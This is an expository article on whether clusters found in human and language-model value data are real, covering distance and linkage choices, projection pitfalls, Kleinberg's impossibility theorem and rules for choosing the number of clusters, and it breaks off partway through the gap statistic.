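# Testing whether clusters of values in human and model data are real

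## What it means for a cluster of values to be real

Cluster analysis is a family of statistical methods for sorting cases into groups by similarity. Researchers who study values apply it to countries, survey respondents, the people who rate the output of AI systems, and language models, and they often report that the cases fall into a few distinct types. Other researchers may find the same types in other data, or the types may be little more than a product of the method, because clustering algorithms return groups from any data. Whether a published grouping is real therefore depends on what the researchers mean by "real" and which checks they ran.

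### From a table of answers to groups

The data come in a table where each row is a case (a country, a person, a rater, a model), each column is a question about values, and each cell holds an answer, such as how important religion is to the respondent on a scale from 1 to 4. A row is that case's value profile. To compare two profiles, an analyst chooses a distance, which is a measure of how different they are. The most familiar one, Euclidean distance, squares the difference on each question, adds up the squares and takes the square root. A cluster is a set of cases that are more similar to each other than to the rest. Only some definitions also require a gap around the set, and this inconsistency causes much confusion.

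Many of the country tables come from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and gives representative national samples a standard questionnaire on religion, family, politics, tolerance and similar subjects. By 2020 it had covered almost 120 societies in seven waves. The eighth wave runs from 2024 to 2026, according to the survey's call for investigators.

Research on individuals often starts with the ten basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. The theory places them around a circle, with compatible values side by side. Schwartz regarded that circle as a continuum, with no natural place to cut, and wrote that "our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary". In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz,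 Cieciuch and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 values and left researchers free to work with 19, ten, four or two. The ten values group the columns of the table, while most claims about types of people or countries group its rows, but both kinds of grouping raise the same question about cutting a continuum.

The best-known clustering algorithm, k-means, requires the analyst to choose the number of clusters, k, in advance. It starts from k randomly chosen centres and assigns every case to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its cases, reassigns the cases, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Different random starts can produce different groupings, so analysts usually run it many times and keep the result in which cases lie closest to their centres. The algorithm doesn't measure whether there is empty space between the groups.

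K-means divides data into however many groups, k, the analyst chooses, even when the data form a single bell curve. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) uses figures from a national health survey in which American men in their twenties averaged 69.3 inches, with a standard deviation of 2.92 inches and roughly a bell curve around the mean. With k set to three, k-means cuts any bell curve 0.61 standard deviations either side of the mean, which here is at about 67.5 and 71.1 inches. The middle group gets 46 percent of the men and the outer groups get 27 percent each. Setting k to five would divide the same men into five groups.

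Letting the software choose the number of clusters does not remove the problem. In *Entia Non Sunt Multiplicanda*, Toffalini, Girardi and colleagues (2022) simulated samples of 200 people from a single population, each person with eight modestly correlated scores (r = 0.30). They then ran a method that describes data as a sum of bell-shaped groups and picks the number of groups by weighing fit against complexity. In all 1,000 repetitions, it selected two, three or four groups instead of one. The groups typically differed only in whether their members scored low, middling or high on everything. The methods they tested mostly gave the right answer when the scores were nearly uncorrelated, so the correlation causes the false groups. Answers to value questions are usually correlated too.

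The same researchers reviewed 191 published studies, mostly from cognitive and clinical psychology, that clustered human participants. None concluded that its sample formed a single group. A third of them looked only for two or more groups, so they could not have reached that conclusion.

Hierarchical clustering, the other common approach, builds a tree and doesn't require choosing k in advance. In its usual form, each case starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly joins the two nearest groups until only one remains. A rule called the linkage defines the distance between two groups. A dendrogram is a drawing of the tree in which the height of each join shows how unlike the joined groups are. To get clusters, an analyst cuts the tree at some height and takes the branches below the cut.

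Long branches between an early join and the next one up suggest compact, well-separated groups. The left-to-right order of the tips is a poor guide to similarity. Holmes and Huber, in their textbook chapter *Clustering*, compare a dendrogram to a hanging mobile whose arms can swing round at every joint, so two countries printed side by side may belong to branches that meet only at the top. They also warn that the method will produce a tree, and hence groups, even when the data contain no real groups.

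Two analyses of the same cases often give two groupings, and researchers need a number for how well these agree. The usual choice is the adjusted Rand index, which works on pairs of cases. Call the number of all pairs N, the number of pairs that share a group in the first grouping P, the number that share one in the second Q, and the number that share one in both T. If the two groupings had nothing to do with each other, T would come out at about E = PQ/N. The index is

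(T − E) / ((P + Q)/2 − E),

which is 1 for identical groupings, about 0 for chance agreement and below 0 for anything worse.

Suppose one analyst splits six countries, A to F, into ABC and DEF, and another splits them into AB and CDEF. Here N is 15, P is 6, Q is 7, T is 4 and E is 2.8, so the index is 1.2/3.7, or 0.32. The score is low because the groupings disagree about one country out of only six. Warrens and van der Hoef (2019) showed in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* that the index mainly reflects the large clusters, because they contain far more pairs. A cluster of 50 contains 1,225 pairs, while a cluster of five contains ten. The score can therefore be high even when one grouping splits up a small cluster from the other completely.

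### Four meanings of "real"

People who call a cluster real may mean that a gap separates it from other clusters, that it reappears in new data, that groups describe the data better than a continuum would, or that the grouping matches or predicts something outside the data. A grouping can have one of these properties without another.

A gap is a region between groups where cases are scarce, and it appears in a plot as a dip between two peaks. Dips also occur by chance. In 1914 a geneticist published a photograph of 175 students in Connecticut lined up by height. The line has two clear peaks, although all the students were men and were measured without shoes. Schilling and colleagues attribute the second peak to sampling chance. When they simulated such samples, very few looked clearly single-peaked. So there is no reason to expect the same dip in another 175 men.

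The three slices of the height curve are the opposite case. If we drew a fresh sample of several thousand men and ran k-means again, the cuts would land within a fraction of an inch of the old ones. The slices are also useful, since a clothing firm could base small, medium and large sizes on them. But the curve has no dip at either cut, and a fair number of men have heights close to the cuts. We should expect reproducible groups from a smooth distribution with a stable shape, so replication alone cannot distinguish slices from types.

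Groups fit better than a continuum when separate groups describe the data better than smooth variation along one or more dimensions does. This can happen even when there is no gap between the groups. In *What are the true clusters?*, the statistician Christian Hennig (2015) constructed a distribution from five bell-shaped groups, two of which share a centre and differ only in how they spread. Five groups is the correct description by construction, but the distribution has only four peaks.

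Beating a rival model is also weaker evidence if the rival is a poor one. In the simulation by Toffalini and colleagues, models with several groups beat the one-group model on the software's own criterion every time, although the data came from one group. This is probably because a single group needs 28 separate correlations to describe eight related scores, while two or three simple groups arranged along a line can approximate those correlations with fewer numbers.

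In the last meaning, a cluster is real if it matches something outside the data. Almost anyone would count men and women as groups, and their average heights differ by 5.2 inches in the survey figures, but the pooled heights still form one hump. Schilling and colleagues give the rule that two equally large bell curves with the same spread show two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. For men's and women's heights, whose spreads differ slightly, the means would have to be about 6.1 inches apart to produce two peaks.

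Toffalini and colleagues suggest 0.4 standard deviations as a plausible difference between groups on a psychological measure, which is far too small to produce a dip on any single question. Differences add up across questions, so two groups that differ by 0.4 on each of 25 uncorrelated questions lie two standard deviations apart in the full space, just at the threshold for a dip. However, few questionnaires contain 25 uncorrelated questions about values.

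An outside category may also leave no trace in the data. Hennig points out that men and women may not differ significantly on a given attitude survey, let alone form separate clusters. Failing to find clusters in value data therefore does not prove that the respondents belong to no real groups. Prediction is evidence for types only where group membership adds information that the underlying scores leave out. The three height slices predict trouser length, but only because height does, and height itself predicts it better.

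### Whether there are true clusters at all

Hennig concludes from cases like these that there is no single true clustering of a data set, because what counts as a good cluster depends on what the clustering is for. He distinguishes realist aims, where researchers hope to discover a structure that exists independently of their analysis, from constructive aims, where they want to divide the data for a practical purpose whether or not the groups differ in any essential way. He lists thirteen traits that someone might want in clusters, including small distances within a cluster, large distances between clusters, stability, a good fit to a probability model and agreement with an outside grouping. Some of these conflict. For example, a long, dense region may be separated from the rest of the data by clear gaps but contain cases that are very far apart. A rule that requires gaps between clusters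 would keep the region whole, while a rule that requires similarity within clusters would split it.

His five-group distribution, for example, has five components, four peaks and, at a suitable cutoff, three regions of high density. K-means with k set to five divides it in yet another way. Each of these is a correct answer to some question. In his handbook chapter *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015), Hennig notes that gaps in the data have little effect on how k-means divides it, which makes the method reasonable for finding a few typical representatives but doubtful for finding separate kinds.

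The choice of questions matters as much as the algorithm. A researcher will find different social classes depending on whether the data cover ownership, occupation, education or who associates with whom, and no automatic procedure can determine which of these the researcher ought to care about.

A claim that distinct types exist is a realist claim, and it can turn out false once "distinct" is defined, so we can't call just any grouping true for some purpose. Such a claim can also bear on what causes people's views, as political opinion in the United States illustrates. Toffalini and colleagues observe that if party allegiance shapes people's views on vaccination and pandemic measures, those views should fall into two clusters. If people instead choose a party to suit views they already hold, the views may form a continuum.

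Psychiatry has gone furthest in testing claims of this kind. Taxometric analysis checks whether the relations among symptoms change abruptly at some point, as they would if there were two distinct kinds of people, or vary smoothly. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 taxometric studies of neurodevelopmental conditions. The studies found that attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and language impairment vary continuously. Most studies of autism reported a distinct category, but many of them had recruited diagnosed and undiagnosed people separately and merged the two samples, and the review's simulations showed that such merging produces false categories from continuous data. A study of values that pooled activists from two opposed parties would run the same risk.

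The reply is compatible with most of Hennig's argument, and he would probably accept it. He asks researchers to state which idea of a true cluster they are using, and he wants groupings confirmed on new data when the analyst has made choices after seeing the original data. His handbook chapter also includes tests for whether the data have any cluster structure. His argument does rule out calling a cluster "real" or "not real" without saying which property is meant.

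### What turns on the answer

Sorting cases into groups simplifies decisions but discards information. In *Clustering*, Holmes and Huber give the example of diabetes, where a yes-or-no diagnosis replaces three separate measurements of blood sugar and hides intermediate states. Grouping can still be worthwhile when the cases lie on a continuum. Toffalini and colleagues accept that diagnoses are useful for deciding who gets services and support at school, whether or not a natural boundary exists, provided nobody then cites the diagnosis as evidence of one.

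When people's values differ, the practical choice is often between serving several groups separately and modelling differences by degree. Suppose an organisation wants an AI system to respect the values of a varied public. If the public consists of four types with few people in between, four versions of the system, or a panel with members from each type, will suit nearly everyone. But if values vary smoothly, any set of types will fit people near the borders badly, so it is better to measure where each person falls on the relevant dimensions and adjust the system's behaviour by degree.

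There can be many of those people. In the height example, about 23 percent of the men are within half an inch of one of the two cuts. A man of 71.0 inches is put in the same group as a man of 67.6 inches, but in a different group from a man of 71.2 inches.

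## How distance and linkage decide the groups

A value profile holds ten or fifty numbers, and most clustering algorithms need the difference between each pair of profiles reduced to a single distance. The analyst has to choose how to score the answers, how to measure distance and how to join groups. Each choice can change which profiles are grouped together, and all of them come before any test of whether the groups are real.

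### Scaling and centring

The World Values Survey asks how important religion is on a scale from 1 to 4 and how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10. When two people give opposite extreme answers to both questions, religion adds 9 to their squared Euclidean distance and divorce adds 81. With raw scores, divorce counts nine times as much only because its scale is longer. Standardising removes this imbalance by subtracting the question's average from each answer and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives every question the same spread.

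Standardising can exaggerate small differences on questions where most people agree. For example, if almost everyone rates stealing 1 or 2 for justifiability while answers about abortion cover the whole scale, one step on stealing can count as much as several steps on abortion. This is useful if small departures from a consensus reveal something about a person, but harmful if they are mostly careless answers. Standardising also does not correct for several questions covering the same topic, so a questionnaire with eight questions on religion and one on the environment will sort people mainly by religion.

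Researchers also need to score refusals and "don't know" answers, or justify leaving them out. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, compared the moral judgments of language models with country averages from the World Values Survey. They scored non-answers as 0, on a scale that otherwise runs from 1 to 10, before averaging each country's answers. With this scoring, a country where a tenth of respondents decline to answer and the rest average 5 gets a score of 4.5, so reluctance to answer looks like disapproval.

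Centring works on the rows of the table instead of the columns. Some people tick high numbers whatever the question, a habit that survey researchers call response style. To remove it, the analyst subtracts each person's average from all of that person's answers, which leaves only how much the person values each thing relative to the others. The analyst then can't distinguish someone who cares more about everything from someone who likes high numbers. Centring also makes each row add up to zero, so a positive score on one value must be offset by negative scores on others. As a result, ten unrelated values with equal spreads will correlate at about −0.11 with each other after centring.

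The choice matters in real data. Schmidt, Seddig and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Profile Analysis of Human Values*, sorted 41,293 Europeans by their scores on Schwartz's ten values, which they estimated with a factor model. They noted that earlier studies had centred the answers or added a term for response style, but did neither. With few groups, the groups' average profiles had clearly different shapes, and no two correlated above 0.7. At six or seven groups, depending on how the model was fitted, the highest correlation rose above 0.9. Two groups now had almost the same priorities and differed mainly in their overall level or in how pronounced the priorities were. Centring would probably have merged two groups that differed only in level. We can't tell from the answers alone whether people in the higher group care more about all the values or just tend to choose higher ratings.

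### What each distance measures

Three people answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 5. A answers (1, 2, 3), B answers (3, 4, 5) and C answers (3, 2, 1). A and B rank the questions in the same order, but B scores each one two points higher. C uses the same numbers as A in reverse order.

| Distance | A to B | A to C | Nearer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, raw scores | 3.46 | 2.83 | C |
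| Euclidean, after centring each person | 0 | 2.83 | B |
| Correlation (1 − r) | 0 | 2 | B |
| Cosine, answers coded 1 to 5 | 0.02 | 0.29 | B |
| Cosine, same answers coded −2 to 2 | 1.20 | 0.80 | C |

Euclidean distance on raw scores measures how similar two people's answers are. B is two points from A on every question, while C matches A on the middle one, so C is nearer. This measure is sensible if the level of an answer is meaningful, as it is when the question asks how often violence is justified.

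Correlation distance is 1 minus the correlation, r, between two profiles. It runs from 0 for profiles that rise and fall together to 2 for exact opposites, and it suits questions about whether two people have the same priorities. A and B are at distance 0. The measure ignores how high people score and how strongly they feel, so (3, 3, 4) and (1, 1, 5) are also at distance 0, though the first person barely has a preference. It is undefined for someone who gives the same answer throughout. Mohammadi and colleagues used correlation distance to draw dendrograms of language models. They don't name a linkage rule in their description, so readers have to look for it in their code.

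Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two profiles, each drawn as an arrow from the point where all answers are zero. Doubling every number in a profile doesn't change the distance, but adding a constant does. Whether cosine suits survey answers therefore depends on whether zero has a meaning on the scale. If an analyst codes the scale from 1 to 5, A is nearer to B. If the analyst codes "neither agree nor disagree" as zero, A leans against two of the three statements while B leans towards two, and A is nearer to C. With that coding, the distance shows whether two people lean the same way on the same issues. Cosine is also the usual choice for embeddings, the long lists of numbers that software uses to represent pieces of text.

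Jaccard distance measures how much two lists differ. One question in the World Values Survey offers eleven qualities that children might learn at home and lets respondents pick up to five. If one person picks independence, hard work and imagination, and another picks independence, hard work and obedience, they share two of the four qualities that either picked, so the Jaccard distance is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. Simple matching also counts the seven qualities that neither picked as agreement, so it puts them only 2/11, or 0.18, apart. Jaccard is the better measure when picking something is more informative than leaving it out. In simulations of presence-absence data, *A comparison of different clustering approaches for high-dimensional presence-absence data* (2021) found that a method similar to k-means recovered the true groups better with Jaccard than with simple matching.

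Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two distributions of answers, such as the shares of two countries' respondents who chose each option. For each option, the analyst multiplies the share in the first distribution, P, by the logarithm of P/Q, where Q is the share in the second, and adds up the results. The total measures how much worse Q predicts answers that follow P than P itself does. The result depends on which distribution comes first, so analysts often average the two directions, which gives half the sum of (P − Q) ln(P/Q).

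This measure gives great weight to rare answers. A difference between 50 and 55 percent on one option adds 0.0024 to the averaged version, while a difference between 1 and 6 percent adds 0.045, nearly 19 times as much. If one group never picks an option that the other picks, the divergence is infinite. In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) gave 17 language models dilemmas with ten possible answers, each written to reflect a different cultural region, and compared how often each model chose each region's answer. They added 0.0000000001 to the shares to avoid infinities. An option with 5 percent in one model and none in another would then add 0.50 to the divergence, but only 0.16 if the constant were 0.0001. The constant probably made no difference in their data, because even the least popular region, Eastern Europe, got at least 2.7 percent of every model's choices. In a smaller sample with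 some options unused, an arbitrary constant could decide the groups.

### How linkage joins the groups

A distance between cases is not yet a distance between groups. The four common linkage rules supply one as follows.

- Single linkage takes the distance between the two closest members, one from each group.
- Complete linkage takes the distance between the two members that are furthest apart.
- Average linkage takes the mean distance over all pairs with one member in each group.
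- Ward linkage joins the two groups whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between cases and the centres of their groups.

At each step, Ward linkage merges the two groups with the smallest value of ab/(a + b) times the squared distance between their centres, where a and b are the numbers of cases in the two groups. With centres one unit apart, this value is 5 for two groups of ten and 1 for two groups of two. Small groups therefore tend to merge early, and the final groups tend to be of similar size. The Moral Machine experiment, an online study of the dilemmas of driverless cars, used this rule to sort countries into three groups.

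Suppose six people are on a line at 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3, 4.6 and 6. The gaps between neighbours grow steadily from 1 to 1.4, so there is no natural break. All four rules begin by joining 0 and 1. Single linkage then adds 2.1, because its distance of 1.1 from the nearest member of that pair is the smallest left. It adds 3.3 and then 4.6 in the same way, so when two groups remain, one has five people and the other has only the person at 6.

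Complete linkage measures distance to the farthest member of a group, so the point at 2.1 is 2.1 from the left pair but only 1.2 from 3.3. It joins 3.3, and 4.6 then joins 6. The middle pair is 3.3 from the left pair and 3.9 from the right pair, so it joins the left pair, leaving groups of four and two. Average linkage gives the same groups, with distances of 2.2 and 2.6 at this last choice, as does Ward linkage, with values of 4.84 and 6.76.

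K-means gives a third answer. Of all divisions into two groups, three and three has the smallest total squared distance from the centres, at 5.85, compared with 7.04 for four and two. Ward linkage is also designed to minimise this total, but it cannot undo an early merger, so it misses the three-and-three division. If the last three people moved ten units to the right, all five methods would divide the six into three and three. Without such a wide gap, the groups depend on the method.

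Single linkage produced chaining here, in which a group grows by adding one near neighbour after another until its two ends have little in common. In a survey, a string of moderates can join two opposed camps this way. Single linkage often returns one huge group and a few stragglers, which makes it useful for spotting outliers and for finding groups with empty space around them. Complete linkage guarantees that no two members of a group are further apart than the height of the cut, but it sometimes separates close neighbours.

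Tied distances cause another problem. Three respondents can all be equally far apart, and on four-point scales this happens often. Standard software joins two groups at a time, so it has to break the tie, often by row order. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) proves that every method restricted to two-way joins can give different trees for the same cases if they are relabelled. Shuffling the rows and rerunning the analysis is an easy way to check for this.

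No linkage rule is best for every data set. *ClusBench* (2026), a collection of data sets with known classes for testing clustering methods, includes results for all eight rules in the standard hierarchical clustering function of the statistics program R, because typically at least one of them captures the classes in a given data set reasonably well. Researchers can identify that rule by comparing the results with the known classes, but they can't do this for values, for which no classes are known.

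### The shapes that other algorithms produce

In k-means, the border between two groups is a straight line (or a flat surface) halfway between their centres. The method works well for round groups of similar width. It tends to cut a long group into pieces, and it assigns points at the edge of a wide group to a narrow neighbour. Because the method squares distances, a few extreme cases can pull a centre towards them.

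A Gaussian mixture model treats the data as a sum of bell-shaped groups, each with its own share of the population, centre, width and tilt. The software adjusts these to make the observed data as probable as possible, then gives each case a probability of belonging to each group. Unlike k-means, the model allows for long, tilted and overlapping groups, but this flexibility requires many parameters. With ten values, each group needs ten averages and 55 variances and covariances, which is too many to estimate reliably from a small sample.

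Latent class models, for yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, and latent profile models, for numerical scores, usually simplify by assuming that answers to different questions are unrelated within a group. Schmidt and colleagues made this assumption in both of their analyses of the European value data, and in one they also gave all groups the same spread on each value. Such a model can explain correlations only by differences between groups. Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle correlate by design, so the model may need extra groups to reproduce a smooth pattern, much as in the simulation by Toffalini and colleagues.

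Density methods look for crowded regions of any shape separated by emptier space. The best-known, DBSCAN, needs a radius and a minimum number of cases. Any case with that many others within the radius is part of a dense region, regions that touch form one cluster, and isolated cases count as noise. In their handbook chapter *Unsupervised Methods*, Bacher, Pöge and Wenzig (2022) give an example of two curved groups that k-means cannot tell apart, and warn that DBSCAN's results are very sensitive to the minimum number.

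HDBSCAN in effect runs through all radii instead of fixing one, builds a tree of the dense regions that appear and split along the way, and keeps those that last longest. The analyst still sets a minimum cluster size. Of the methods here, density methods come closest to testing for a gap between groups, but they can leave most people unassigned. They also need many cases. With 200 respondents and 40 questions, nearly everyone is far from everyone else, and random clumps are hard to tell from real ones.

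### Projecting onto two dimensions

Points in 40 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so researchers often reduce each profile to two numbers, either to draw a map or before clustering. Toffalini and colleagues found that almost none of the published cluster analyses they reviewed reduced the dimensions before clustering. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* did, using two components that accounted for 85 percent of the variance to sort 151 medical and technical professionals into three groups by their attitudes to AI.

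Those components came from principal component analysis, or PCA, which finds the direction in which the cases vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. A plot of the first two components can hide groups that are separated in another direction. Suppose people vary on two dimensions, with variances of 9 and 4, and split into two equal camps on a third, centered at −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each camp. The camps are ten standard deviations apart, but the third dimension has a variance of only 1.04. A plot of the first two components keeps 93 percent of the variance but shows a single cloud, so a high share of variance doesn't guarantee that the groups will be visible.

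The reverse error is milder with PCA. A PCA projection never moves two cases further apart, so a wide gap in the plot also exists in the full data. But the projection can make a poor grouping look good. If a survey has ten uncorrelated questions with bell-shaped answers, and we split the respondents in half at the average of one question, two people from opposite halves are typically only 7 percent further apart than two from the same half. If we keep only that question and one other, the figure is 39 percent. The data have no clusters in either case, but silhouettes and plots will look much better in two dimensions.

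T-SNE and UMAP, two newer mapping methods, can produce gaps that the data do not contain. T-SNE converts the distances from each case to the others into probabilities of being its neighbour, using a wider neighbourhood in sparse regions and a narrower one in crowded regions. It then arranges the points on the page to reproduce those probabilities as closely as it can. UMAP links each case to a set number of nearest neighbours, often 15, then pulls linked points together and pushes unlinked ones apart. Both methods are designed to keep neighbours together and do little to preserve long distances.

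With small neighbourhoods, chance thin spots in a smooth cloud of points can appear as gaps between islands. The widths of the islands and the distances between them mean little, because both methods even out differences in density. Two large islands at opposite ends of a UMAP plot may come from nearby regions of the data. The maps can also hide structure by spreading out a small, tight group until it looks like its surroundings. Running HDBSCAN on UMAP output is common with text, but UMAP tends to exaggerate the gaps that HDBSCAN uses to separate clusters. It is safer to cluster on the original distances, use the map only for display, and redraw it with several neighbourhood sizes and random starts.

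### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

A better method is unlikely to make these choices unnecessary. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no function that takes the distances between cases and returns one grouping can meet three modest conditions at once.

- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the grouping unchanged.
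- Richness: for every possible grouping of the cases, some set of distances leads to it.
- Consistency: shrinking distances within the groups and stretching distances between them leaves the grouping unchanged.

A case with four people illustrates the proof. Suppose a function returns one group for some distances and the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} for others, as richness requires. We start with the distances that give one group. Because everybody is in the same group, consistency lets us shrink any distance without changing the result, so we make the distances within each pair tiny and those between the pairs moderate. We then multiply all the distances by a large number. By scale invariance, the function must still return one group. But the pairs are now tighter and farther apart than in the data for which the function returned two pairs, so consistency requires it to return two pairs here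 too, which is a contradiction.

As *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) spells out, this argument implies that a method that is both scale invariant and consistent cannot return a single group for some data and several for other data. A method that can find "no clusters" in one survey and three in another must therefore break one of those two conditions.

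Kleinberg uses single linkage with three stopping rules to show that any two of the conditions are compatible. Stopping at a fixed number of groups violates richness. Stopping at a fixed distance violates scale invariance, since the answer then depends on the units. Stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency. Anyone who cuts a dendrogram is choosing a stopping rule like these. K-means violates both richness and consistency. It violates consistency because, if the members of one large group draw together into two tight clumps, the best division into two groups may now split that large group.

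The standard reply is that consistency is too strict a condition. Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, start with a good division into six groups. They shrink distances within the groups and stretch distances between them, as the condition allows, and three groups then describe the data better. This can happen when some of the groups move much further apart than others. The original six are no worse than before, but a consistent method cannot switch to the better three. The paper proposes placing the conditions on scores that rate groupings, rather than on the methods. Under this version, tightening the groups and moving them apart must not lower the score of that grouping, but the score of another may rise more. Several natural scores meet all three conditions in this form. One compares, for each case, the distance to the nearest group centre with the distance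 to the second nearest.

Kuroda and colleagues respond by considering trees, which can show both the large group and the two clumps inside it. They prove that infinitely many tree-building methods meet hierarchical versions of the three conditions, including a form of single linkage that can join more than two groups at a time. Similar forms of complete, average and Ward linkage do not meet them. They also prove that any finite collection of methods that meet the conditions will agree on clusters that are separated enough. The methods differ on less separated clusters, which probably make up most of the clusters in value data.

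Both replies refute the claim that clustering has no coherent theory, but they don't give an analyst a single correct grouping, because someone still has to choose a score or a place to cut the tree.

### Comparing many analyses

If several choices are defensible, an analyst can try each one and see how much the groups change. Steegen and colleagues (2016) used the term "multiverse" for the many data sets that the same raw data can produce, one for each combination of reasonable processing steps. Results depend on analysts' choices throughout social science. *Investigating the analytical robustness* (2026) reports on 100 published studies, for each of which at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind one claim. Seventy-four percent of the reanalyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34 percent gave the same result within a set tolerance.

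Three ways of scaling, three distances and four linkage rules give 36 combinations, but some make no sense. Ward linkage, for example, needs Euclidean distances, and Kullback–Leibler divergence needs distributions. Hennig insists that analysts choose variables for their relevance to the research question, not to produce a grouping someone wants to promote. Distances should be chosen the same way. Euclidean distance on raw scores compares people's answers, while correlation distance compares their priorities, so the two may give different groups simply because people with similar answers do not have similar priorities. But average and complete linkage on the same distances address the same question, so if they disagree, the groups are in doubt.

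The adjusted Rand index measures how closely two groupings agree. For the six people on the line, the index is 0.35 between single linkage and the other three rules, 0.32 between those three and k-means, and exactly 0 between single linkage and k-means. We would expect such low values from points without a break. Every run should use the same number of groups, k, so that differences in k don't mix with differences in method. The index also relies on the assumption that cluster sizes are fixed in advance. According to *Adjusting the adjusted Rand Index* (2020), every cluster study violates this assumption, so small differences in the index deserve little attention.

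Bacher and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind by reanalysing the 2018 Austrian Social Survey, in which 1,200 adults answered questions about whether they felt recognised by society, such as whether people accept them as they are and whether they have any influence on government. Earlier researchers had reduced eight items to two answer categories each and found four groups with a latent class model. Fitting the same model with different software left the groups almost unchanged, with an agreement index above 0.99. Keeping the original ordered answers instead of two categories lowered the index to 0.71 for four groups and 0.38 for six.

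Bacher and colleagues quote thresholds by which 0.71 is moderate agreement and anything up to 0.65 is poor. They regard the four groups as stable and the six as unstable. That judgment is reasonable but limited, because they held the number of groups fixed for the comparison. With the ordered answers, the criterion that had originally indicated four groups indicated seven. They also changed only the coding and the software, so we cannot tell from these figures how another distance or family of algorithms would have grouped the same respondents.

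Many robustness checks don't report whether the clusters keep the same members. *Strengthening health promotion at the local level*, a study of Swiss municipalities, tried three combinations of distance and linkage and concluded from looking at the dendrograms that all three suggested four clusters. But two analyses can both give four clusters and put different municipalities in them. An adjusted Rand index would have shown how closely the groupings agreed.

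High agreement between methods is also limited evidence that clusters are real. K-means, Ward linkage and complete linkage all tend to produce compact groups, so they may cut a continuum such as height in similar places. Agreement between methods with different tendencies, such as Ward linkage and HDBSCAN, is stronger evidence.

An average index can also hide which cases are in doubt. *Debt relief and remittances can offset foreign aid cuts for most countries* (2026) sorts countries into four groups by economic data, and its k-means runs agreed almost perfectly, with a mean index of 0.993. Switching to Ward linkage kept the broad pattern but moved some countries on the borders between groups. The paper also gives each country a stability score, based on 50 runs that each left out a random tenth of the countries. Analysts could similarly vary the distance and linkage rule, then report the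 share of analyses in which each country or respondent stays in the same group.

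## Choosing the number of groups and the gap statistic

A claim that people fall into three types, rather than two or four, depends on some rule for choosing the number of clusters, k, or for cutting a dendrogram. Most of the common rules cannot return k = 1, so an analyst who uses them will always report at least two groups.

### The elbow

The usual starting point is the within-cluster spread, W_k, which is the sum of the squared distances between each case and the centre of its group. For the six people on a line in the last section, the best groupings into one to six groups have spreads of 25.3, 5.9, 2.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0. The spread always falls as k grows, until every case has its own group, so the largest k always has the smallest W_k. This happens because placing an extra centre on a case that is not already at a centre reduces that case's distance to zero without increasing any other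 case's distance.

The elbow method plots W_k against k and looks for the point where the curve bends from steep to flat. It assumes that separating real groups reduces the spread much more than cutting up a single group does. But the curve for the six people bends sharply at two groups, even though their values have no natural break. Cutting any evenly filled line into k equal pieces divides the spread by k², so the curve falls from 100% to 25%, 11% and 6% of the original spread and bends at two regardless of what the data represent.

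In *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, Schubert (2022) plotted the elbow curve for several artificial data sets and found that it looked much the same for three clear groups, for evenly spread points and for a single bell-shaped cloud. The two axes also have unrelated units, so stretching the plot can move the apparent bend. Formulas that locate the bend automatically do no better. Eight that Schubert tried on the evenly spread points chose between four and six groups. On the single cloud, two of them chose 21 groups when he allowed up to 25.

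### The silhouette and the Calinski–Harabasz index

Two popular scores compare the spread within groups with the distance between them. For the silhouette, let a be a case's average distance to the other members of its group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The case's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

which is close to 1 for a case deep inside its group, 0 for one on a border and negative for one that lies closer to another group. The analyst averages the scores over all cases and picks the k with the highest average. If we divide the six people into three and three, the person at 3.3 has an a of 2.0 and a b of 2.27, and so scores only 0.12.

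The Calinski–Harabasz index, also called the variance ratio criterion, is

CH(k) = [(W_1 − W_k) / (k − 1)] / [W_k / (n − k)],

where n is the number of cases. The top half measures the spread between groups and the bottom half the spread within them, each adjusted for k, and the analyst again picks the k with the highest value. The formula resembles the F-statistic that researchers use to test whether group averages differ. Schubert warns against reading it as such a test, because the algorithm has already chosen the groups to make their averages differ.

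For the six people, the average silhouette supports two groups (0.51, against 0.42 for three), but the Calinski–Harabasz index supports three (15.7, against 13.3 for two).

Neither score is defined for k = 1, because the silhouette needs a nearest other group and the Calinski–Harabasz formula would divide by zero. In *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, Tibshirani and Walther (2005) point out that replacing k − 1 with k in the formula would not help, since the index would then be zero for one group and positive for any larger number. When they generated 50 data sets without clusters, the index was highest for two groups every time.

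Some researchers add a cutoff to make up for this. *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, for example, counts clusters as detected when the silhouette is at least 0.5. But a single bell curve, such as men's heights, has an average silhouette of about 0.55 if we cut it in half at the mean. Adding unrelated questions lowers the silhouette, so the same cutoff can also reject real groups in a long questionnaire. A high silhouette shows that the groups are compact relative to their distance apart, but we need to compare it with values from unclustered data to know whether it is unusual.

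### How the gap statistic works

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001) use that comparison to choose k in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*. W_k falls as k increases even without clusters, so they test whether it falls faster in the real data than in data with no groups. The procedure has five steps.

1. Cluster the real data for each k from 1 up to some maximum and record log W_k.
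2. Generate B reference datasets of the same size, with cases scattered evenly through a box that covers the range of the real data.
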